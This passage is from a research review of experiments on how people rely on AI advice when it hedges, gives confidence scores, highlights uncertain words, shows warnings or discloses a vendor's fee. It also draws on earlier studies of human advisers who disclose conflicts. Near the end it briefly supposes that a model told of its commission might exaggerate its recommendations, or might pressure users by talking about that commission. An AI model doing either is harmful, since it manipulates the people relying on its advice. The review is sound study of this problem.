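| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Description, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 | −0.07 |

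The last two columns apply the same formulas to the acceptance rates. Both kinds of hedge lowered the threshold to the same level. Hedges on wrong moves raised detection (d′) above its level with the description alone, and did about as well as letting people see the board. Hedges from the model's own uncertainty produced a lower d′ than the description alone, though this difference was not statistically significant on the researchers' own measures.

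The model's hedges identified wrong moves only slightly better than random placement would have, since 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. When the model hedged on a right move, acceptance of that move dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of doubt as reassurance.

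Better calibration alone would not solve this problem. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely it was that each piece was the intended one. Across all recorded turns, its average confidence in its pick was 55% and its accuracy was 53%. On the harder turns that people judged, however, its confidence distinguished right picks from wrong ones no better than chance. The model also became overconfident when the researchers added similar-looking pieces to the set. Errors became much more common, but its stated uncertainty hardly changed, because it tended to settle on one of the lookalikes with almost as much confidence as on the right piece.

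The participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences, and a real system has no answer key. Still, the experiment suggests fairly clearly that when an AI expresses doubt, people accept fewer of its answers, which reduces over-reliance almost by definition. The doubt helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only if it falls mainly on the wrong ones. A description that people could compare with their own instruction helped them detect errors without any expression of doubt.

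Even when an AI expresses doubt in the right cases, people may not make better decisions. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. More detailed displays do not necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking doubtful words made people agree with the AI more, but there was no sign that they got better at spotting errors.

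### Confident wording in several languages

If the benefit depends on the AI expressing doubt where it is warranted, it matters how often models word wrong answers confidently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured this in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, along with how much people rely on confident wording. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 exam questions in each language. Because models' answers rarely include statements of certainty unless prompted, the prompts included examples of confident and doubtful phrasing to imitate. Native or advanced speakers then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and a classifier trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers.

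On average, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, such as "I am 100% sure it is", were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. Strongly worded answers were no more accurate than doubtful ones for the Llama models, and only slightly more accurate for GPT-4o.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited bilingual speakers, 45 for each language, and showed them hard geography questions in English and in their other language. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers left Mandarin out of this test because the models produced too few phrases expressing doubt in it.

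| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Both rates multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row estimates the chance that a person relies on a wrong answer, given that the AI has worded it strongly. That chance is more than one and a half times as high in Japanese as in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o did the same, using weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers. But people also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. A phrase that signals real doubt in one language may be politeness in another, so translating a warning may not preserve its effect.

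The researchers conclude that this greater reliance cancels out the benefit of the extra hedging, but their calculation doesn't quite establish that. It covers only strongly worded answers and leaves out how often models use strong wording, which they do less in Japanese. An overall comparison would need to add up the risk across strong, moderate and weak phrases. The error rates also come from 2024 models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but there is less reason to expect that people now read the phrases differently.

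Leaving out statements of confidence doesn't prevent overreliance. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in English in which people relied on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. People seem to treat an answer as certain when it comes with no statement of confidence.

### When stated confidence counts for little

Outside short experiments, people can also learn how reliable an AI is by watching it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 matches in which 23 experienced quiz players teamed up with 16 AI agents that other people had built. The players did not know which models were behind the agents' nicknames. On some questions, an AI could answer on its own unless its team had muted it beforehand. On others, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

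The teams achieved complementarity. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. The players switched from a right answer to a wrong one from the AI only 1.7% of the time.

Confidence scores had little to do with this success. One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, reviewed match videos and recorded the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Agreement with an AI accounted for 54.8% of the decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and confidence scores for 2.2%. Decisions based on the players' own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those based on confidence scores. The second figure is imprecise because teams so rarely gave confidence as their reason,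 and the researchers did not vary the scores experimentally. But they also found that using the AI's confidence to choose between a human answer and an AI answer was close to guessing.

Confidence scores from different systems are also hard to compare. On a question about chemical elements, one agent suggested carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly suggested nitrogen with 87%. The agents had different developers, so 90% from one could mean something quite different from 90% from another. A bank that buys AI tools from several vendors would have the same problem.

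The players paid more attention to track records. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their AIs left on. When two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later on. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which stated confidence influenced people, but the accuracy they observed for themselves had a stronger effect on whether they accepted the AI's advice. Quiz players hear the right answer within seconds, so the tournament results may not apply to people such as loan officers, who get feedback more slowly.

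People may also resist confident advice when acting on it means accusing somebody. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge short accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident, half of them lies. A fictitious AI lie detector, described to some participants as 89% accurate and to others as 54% accurate, rated each account on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants then set their own slider.

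People moved the accurate detector's verdicts of lying an average of 17 points toward the truthful end, but moved its verdicts of truthfulness by less than 3 points. The shift in verdicts of lying was larger when the detector's stated confidence was very high, although the researchers had expected people to stay closer to the detector when its confidence was higher.

The slider itself could produce part of this pattern. Someone who was mildly inclined to believe people, ignored the AI and set every slider at +25 would be 30 points from a hesitant verdict of −5 and 70 points from a confident one of −45. The same person's distance from verdicts of truthfulness would show no steady trend with confidence, and the researchers found none. Participants did not give an answer before they saw the verdict, so the data cannot show whether confidence itself made them less willing to follow the AI.

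The loss in accuracy does not depend on which point on the slider is taken to separate truths from lies. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen true account scores higher than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants with the accurate detector scored 0.76, and the detector alone scored 0.90. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to move further from its verdicts, though laypeople generally detect lies no better than chance. Participants were right to ignore the confidence levels, which the researchers had assigned at random, but they overrode too many of the verdicts.

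Reluctance to accuse can be reasonable when the consequences are real. Under the rejection rule, a person with no other evidence should reject a verdict of lying that is wrong 11% of the time if a false accusation is more than about eight times as bad as a missed lie. In this experiment, false accusations harmed nobody and the instructions asked only for a guess, so the participants may have carried the caution over from ordinary life.

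### Saying "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required people to give an answer, but at work they can often postpone a decision or admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so people could not gain by trusting it.

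In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined: no AI | Declined: with AI | Right: no AI | Right: with AI |
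|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, reminders of payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid conditions, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Some of them must therefore have given up right answers that they would have reached alone. People with AI were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 where the researchers asked for confidence, compared with 30 for people without it.

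The researchers did not vary how sure the AI sounded, so these experiments can't show whether an AI that expressed doubt would have restored people's willingness to decline. They do show how strongly an available answer affects people when nothing marks it as doubtful. The questions were also extreme. Declining less often would be sensible with an AI that is usually right, and the researchers note that they have not tested that case.

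Payment helped a little. Under the payment terms, declining is the better choice whenever an answer is less than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment with reminders, people lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Payment increased declining by a similar amount with and without AI, although the researchers had predicted that AI would weaken this effect.

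Payment changed deference more clearly. People asked for advice on fewer questions when money was at stake (4.5 of the six, against 5.3 without payment, in the experiment with reminders), and they were right more often. When advice appeared automatically, payment still doubled their accuracy, from 7% to 14%, but raised declining by only 6 points, so they must have overridden the advice more often. Most of them could still have done better, since people without AI got 27% right whether or not they were paid.

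## Experiments on the form and cause of the stated uncertainty

In most of the experiments above, the AI's stated uncertainty applied to a whole answer. A system can also mark the words it is uncertain about, score its confidence in each claim in its reasoning, or explain why it is uncertain. These choices can affect how readily people accept an answer and whether they look for evidence elsewhere.

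### Doubt about a word, a claim or a whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* gives the most direct comparison of different forms of uncertainty. Its 192 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Everyone read the same answers, but the four groups of 48 differed in how they were shown the model's uncertainty. The first group was shown none, and the second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the words on a red background, which was darker for words the model had given a lower probability. All participants could follow links in the answer or search the web.

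| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 61.7% |
| Score for each claim | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 0.69 | 64.8% |

The d′ and c columns are calculated from the acceptance rates, as before. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty, a statistically significant difference. Acceptance rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading mainly made people less likely to reject answers. The researchers suggest that the shading reassured people. A few red words may have made the rest of the answer seem reliable.

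Word probabilities are also an imperfect guide to truth. A model may split its probability between "often" and "usually" but assign a high probability to a false dose. Bo and colleagues, who also used word probabilities, cite earlier work in which the likelihood that a person would edit a word was a better basis for highlighting it.

Breaking advice into smaller parts had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice and 66.9% when they also saw its advice for each type of input, with explanations. The gain came from people following the AI more often, as it did with explanations alone. Overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

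The diagram of claims reduced how often people checked the AI's answers but did not change how often they agreed with them. People who saw the diagram clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. The researchers think people treated the diagram as a form of checking, although its scores came from the same model as the answer and so were not an independent check.

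People who saw the diagram seem to have skipped mostly web searches they didn't need. They searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong, about the same as the overall rate among people who saw no uncertainty, but on only 15.7% of the questions it got right. Searching more selectively did not improve their accuracy, though.

Each form of uncertainty had its own display, and the shaded words also had their own scoring method. The experiment can't separate the effect of finer detail from the effects of these other differences, such as the use of a diagram. The researchers used typical scores without correcting them for overconfidence, so better scores might have produced different results.

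### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one repays and the other loses their job and defaults. More records of past loans would not help the bank's system tell them apart, although a new kind of information, such as their employers' finances, might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A system trained on few beekeepers who are paid once a year will make uncertain predictions about the next one, and more records of such applicants would help.

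The cause of the uncertainty should matter to a reviewer because it suggests whether their own judgement is likely to be better than the AI's. An officer who knows the honey trade may well judge the beekeeper better than the system does. But when the file doesn't settle the question, the officer has no advantage without information from outside it. At the same stated confidence, a reviewer with relevant knowledge therefore has more reason to override a model that lacks that knowledge than one that is uncertain because the data are noisy.

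Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people respond to this difference. In one experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses from four facts, such as living space and number of bedrooms. They then saw an AI's price range and could revise their estimates. The AI's stated uncertainty varied from 3% to 90%. At 3%, a house valued at $100,000 had a range of $97,000 to $103,000. Half the participants learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", and everyone had to pass a test on what the term meant.

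People gave the advice less weight as the range widened. This was sensible, because the researchers had set the midpoint of each range further from the true price when the stated uncertainty was higher. The cause of the uncertainty made no significant difference, though weight fell about one and a half times as steeply for knowledge uncertainty as for data uncertainty (p = 0.08).

People whose first estimate already lay inside the AI's range moved much less toward its midpoint. A wider range includes more first estimates, so an AI that reports high uncertainty will often seem to confirm what people already thought.

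In the other experiment, 80 people priced 16 houses. Half saw only the price range, and half also saw a rating, from "very low" to "very high", for each cause of uncertainty. The average weight on advice was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings, not a significant difference. Among people who saw the ratings, a higher rating for either cause lowered the weight by a similar amount. The average weight was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high, and in the second case the median participant ignored the advice completely. An exploratory analysis found that people who saw the ratings rejected advice outright more often when uncertainty was high, although the result for knowledge uncertainty was just short of significance. Holstein and colleagues did not examine effects on the accuracy of the final estimates. With 40 people in each group, they could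 also have missed a moderate difference between the causes.

A larger experiment, reported in *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), did find a difference. In it, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with predictions alone, and uncertainty from noisy data reduced it more than the other kind did. An earlier account of the experiment, *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), adds that people trusted predictions with low stated uncertainty more than predictions alone. A small stated uncertainty can therefore act as an endorsement, much like the high-confidence labels on the logic puzzles.

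The insurance result is the opposite of the non-significant trend in the first house-price experiment. Neither result shows that people reason badly about the causes of uncertainty. Laypeople who estimate a price from a few facts usually have no information that the model lacks, so they have no special reason to override it when its uncertainty comes from missing information. The experiments did not test an officer who knows about beekeeping, for whom the cause should matter most.

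Explaining the AI's uncertainty also had little effect in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. People were equally confident in their decisions with and without the explanation (5.78 out of 7), and their self-reported reliance did not differ.

Professionals say they want different displays for different causes of uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribing clinicians about what an autonomous prescribing system should show when it hands over a case. When the evidence supported several treatments, they preferred a summary of the competing options. When the system had seen too few similar patients, more of them wanted no recommendation at all. LaRocco and colleagues argue that a recommendation in that situation has no valid basis and only invites automation bias. The survey recorded preferences, so it can't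 show whether either display would improve prescribing.

### Does doubt send people to check?

Doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it are separate steps. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that someone may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. All 18 studies in their review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. When a hedge lowers reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people found better evidence or became warier.

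Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate people to check. They studied checking in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and report positive effects on users' experience. People who checked by reading the agent's explanations reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked information sources, but found the process smoother. The higher trust may be justified if the sources confirmed the answer, so this difference doesn't show which kind of checking catches more errors.

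Checking an AI's answer does not guarantee a better one. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who consulted more outside websites were not more accurate. Some checked an answer by asking the same chatbot to confirm it, and even people with little trust in the chatbot let it influence how they checked. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, one participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right. But in the experiment on first-person doubt, people who searched without seeing an AI answer did at least as well as everyone else. People may do better when they search with no answer in mind than when they search to confirm one.

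How hard an answer is to check also seems to matter. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people tended to rely less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

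### One warning for every answer

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Like the notice about the vendor's fee, it is the same every time, so it can help people catch mistakes only by making them read more carefully.

Bo and colleagues compared such a notice with two other changes to the AI's advice. About 100 people saw each version, and another 100 saw the advice unchanged. The notice began "Remember to verify this information". The second version used the red and pink highlighting described earlier, which marked words the model had given a probability below about 61%. The third gave the reasoning but left out the answer, so people had to work it out themselves. Participants answered two logic questions and made two estimates of the number of beans in a jar.

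| Advice | Logic: good advice followed | Logic: bad advice followed | Logic: d′ | Beans: good advice followed | Beans: bad advice followed | Beans: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| With standing notice | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

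The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the beans, following the advice means moving more than halfway toward it, and bad advice is advice no better than the person's own first estimate.

On the logic questions, the notice was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed (p = 0.04). It was also the only version with which people gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice. The improvement is thin evidence that the simplest warning is best, because it rests on two questions and would not survive a standard correction for testing three versions at once. People with the notice spent about as long on the advice as people without it, so there is no sign that they read more carefully. On the beans, the notice did not improve detection.

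*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the standard ChatGPT warning with 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, arguing for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

The trial's title overstates its result. Students in both groups rarely took the advice, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The margin of error is also so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular.

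Todkar (2026) makes the stronger claim in *The Transparency Trap* that a disclaimer can backfire because people take it as a sign of honesty. In the study, 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI for trust and likely correctness, and said how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer, one at the end in plain or bold type, or one in a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect.

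The study's design can't support the claim that disclaimers backfire. Participants made no decisions and their ratings weren't scored against the truth, so the study measured neither reliance nor overconfidence. The AI paragraphs gave general information about AI systems, so the study didn't test how people respond to advice from an AI. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer and 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, which suggests that the question measured something other than the disclaimer's influence. Disclaimers could still increase trust, but the study's evidence for this is a few written comments.

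Todkar also attributes the weak effect of banners to fatigue, meaning that people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. This is plausible, and research on privacy and security warnings supports it, but none of these studies of standing notices lasted long enough to test it. The typical participant in the experiment by Bo and colleagues finished in under ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect that a notice might work only for new or occasional users, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely.

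Warnings about specific answers may hold attention better, but they don't always change behaviour. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that uses a second AI model, by default from a different company, to review each chatbot reply. The extension highlights passages with problems such as overconfidence, possible invention or flattery, and explains each concern. After two weeks, nearly all of the 45 users said they were more aware of potential harms, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. The extension never blocks a reply or requires a response, which keeps it from being a nuisance but also makes it easy to ignore.

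### Wording and placement

The experiments support wording that tells people what to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch errors in three domains. A lender, for example, could replace "this system can make mistakes" with "this system often misjudges seasonal income". Numerical statements of uncertainty may also work better as counts. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin-cancer screening experiment in which stating uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 15 of 100 similar cases", helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately. The benefit varied with age and familiarity with statistics.

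A warning beside the doubtful claim, with a link to the source, should make checking easier than a notice at the foot of the page would. On the loan officer's screen, a note about seasonal income could appear next to the income figure and link to the applicant's bank statements. This is an inference from separate findings, since none of these experiments tested the whole arrangement. However, marking one claim may make people less careful with the rest.

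The evidence on highlighted words conflicts most sharply. Highlighting made people less willing to follow bad advice on the logic questions but more willing to agree with the AI on the medical ones. The logic participants had already committed to an answer and could not consult outside sources, while the medical participants saw the AI's answer immediately and could look things up. People who already disagree with the AI may treat red marks as a reason to keep their answer, while people with no view of their own may take them as a sign that the unmarked text can be trusted. The tasks and displays also differed, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that keeps the questions and highlighting the same and varies whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer.

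## Experiments with human advisers who disclose a conflict

Hedges and warnings concern an AI system's competence. Most of the evidence on how people respond to a disclosed interest, such as the loan software vendor's fee, comes from older experiments with human advisers. Regulators and professional bodies had made disclosure the usual remedy for conflicts of interest in finance and medicine, and psychologists wanted to know whether it worked. In several of their experiments, disclosure left the people taking the advice worse off. Whether disclosure by an AI adviser would do the same harm depends on what caused the harm in those experiments.

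### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

Much of this concern comes from an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* and detailed in Cain's dissertation of the same title. They assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, worth between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator.

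Estimators earned $5.00 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they gained when their estimator was accurate. The others gained when their estimator guessed too high, earning from $1.00 for a guess 50 cents to $1 above the true value up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above it. Some of these estimators saw a note in large bold type under the advice that disclosed how their adviser earned money.

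| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
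| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Conflicted advisers gave advice about $3.30 above their private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed and about $7.10 above them when it was disclosed. Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned 21% less, although the earnings difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

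This result is harder to interpret because people tended to undervalue the coins, so mildly inflated advice came about as close to the truth as honest advice did. Estimators who knew of the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. They lost money because their individual guesses were further off, some too high and others too low.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore designed a second experiment to avoid this problem, with 261 people either advising on or estimating the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Advice averaged about $204,000 when advisers' and estimators' interests matched, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time estimators discounted the advice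 significantly more after a disclosure, but Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

The researchers offer two reasons why disclosing advisers exaggerate. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can inflate it in advance. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both in follow-up studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

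### When disclosure does not make advice worse

In an experiment reported in Chen and Richardson (2016), *Conflict of Interest, Disclosure, and Vertical Relationships*, an adviser recommended one of two assets to a client and suggested a price to offer. Some advisers received an extra payment for selling one of the assets, which biased their recommendations. Telling clients about the payment led to neither kind of exaggeration. It did not change which asset advisers recommended or how often clients rejected the recommendation. Clients still earned more with disclosure, and advisers did worse. Since clients didn't reject more advice, their gain may have come through the price.

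The groups had only 34 and 31 clients, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in bias. The result still contradicts the claim that disclosure generally hurts clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with results favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. That objection seems weaker here, because clients learned only that an extra payment existed, not its size.

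Evidence is mixed on whether advisers' reputations limit exaggeration. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) cites experiments by other researchers in which disclosure could reduce bias if clients were able to punish advisers or dealt with the same one repeatedly. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers built reputations that clients used to choose between them. These advisers showed little self-serving bias without disclosure, but disclosure introduced some bias, which clients found hard to detect.

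Professional norms may explain part of the disagreement. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes studies in which disclosing a conflict reminded working advisers of their profession's norms. Disclosure improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm favoured profit.

An AI adviser would exaggerate in the same way only if something that shapes its recommendations changed when the disclosure appeared. If the bank's software prints the fee notice below a recommendation the model has already made, the notice cannot affect that recommendation. A notice in the model's instructions could, because a model trained on human writing might imitate people who sell harder once they have disclosed their commission. The bank could test for this by running the same loan files with and without the notice in the instructions.

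The vendor could also exaggerate strategically by retuning the system after officers start overriding more approvals. A one-off test would miss this because the vendor would need time to see how officers respond.

### Discounting too little

In the model of a sender with a known bias, listeners correct for the bias exactly. One reason people don't is anchoring, in which a number they have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Cain describes an experiment with Moore in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, then 281 million. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were told that it came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, some that the person wanted them to answer too low, and others that it was random or that its source might have had a motive. Students' answers followed the suggestion, and none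 of the warnings made a significant difference.

In a mock trial by Hastie, Schkade and Payne that Cain also cites, the plaintiff asked for either $15–50 million or $50–150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, even though the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

People who are suspicious of conflicted advisers in general may also still trust their own. Sah and colleagues tested this with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic in the US. Before their appointments, some received a letter saying that their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of patients knew about the conflict, but the letter did not change their trust in the doctor or how often they missed appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the conflict said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.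 Changing doctors is hard for someone who is ill, so some patients may have had little use for the information.

Discounting can be large in other settings. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, estimate that people value research papers with a conflict of interest at 61% of the value of papers without one. Whether this discount is too large or too small depends on how biased the conflicted papers are.

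Even random numbers cause anchoring, so it should carry over to AI whenever reviewers see the system's figure before settling on their own and cannot tell how biased it is, as with the notice of the vendor's fee. The case is weaker for a recommendation to approve or refuse, which contains no number.

### Pressure to help the adviser

The six experiments by Sah and colleagues tested whether disclosure itself makes advice harder to refuse. In the first, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh acted as advisers or choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice to roll for small prizes and could see all the prizes for each die. In a pilot, 98% of people preferred die A. Some advisers would get their own roll only if the chooser picked die B, and some of these advisers had to write the chooser a note ending "it is in my interest that you choose die B". The chooser then decided in front of the adviser.

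When a conflicted adviser recommended the worse die, 53% of choosers took it without a disclosure and 81% took it with one. Choosers who read the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favour. Disclosure also raised compliance from 36% to 82% when the top prize was $50, and from 64% to 87% when the adviser knew about a prize that the chooser couldn't see.

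Disclosure did not make the recommendations significantly more biased in any of these experiments. But in the first, advisers whose choosers took the worse die could then pick either die for themselves, and 62% of those who had disclosed picked the better one, compared with 33% of those who had not. This fits moral licensing, since advisers who had disclosed may have felt less need to act as if they believed their own advice.

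The researchers then varied the circumstances of the disclosure to see what would reduce the pressure. The table shows how many choosers took the worse die when their adviser recommended it.

| Change | Adviser discloses and watches the choice | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| An outside source discloses the conflict | 84% | 52% |
| An outside source discloses it, and the adviser knows | 92% | 72% |
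| An outside source discloses it, and the adviser doesn't know | 92% | 47% |
| The chooser decides after the adviser has left | 88% | 59% |
| The chooser can reconsider after the adviser has left | 88% | 50% |

Learning of the conflict lowered trust about equally whether the adviser or an outside source disclosed it, and most of the pressure came from the personal encounter. Many of these percentages are imprecise because they come from groups of only about 25 choosers.

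Deciding in private reduced the pressure but did not remove it. Among choosers who decided after the adviser had left, 59% took the worse die after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one. These choosers knew that the adviser would learn their choice days later, from whether a gift voucher arrived.

For this pressure to affect a loan officer, the officer would have to believe that someone loses if they refuse, that this person will find out, and that this person's opinion matters. A fee paid to a distant company probably doesn't meet these conditions. It might if the vendor's representative visits the branch and reads the log of overrides, or if the officer's own manager has a bonus tied to the product. A chatbot could create this pressure by itself if users feel they are letting it down when they refuse, as they might if it talks about its own commission in the first person.

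### Fear of signalling distrust

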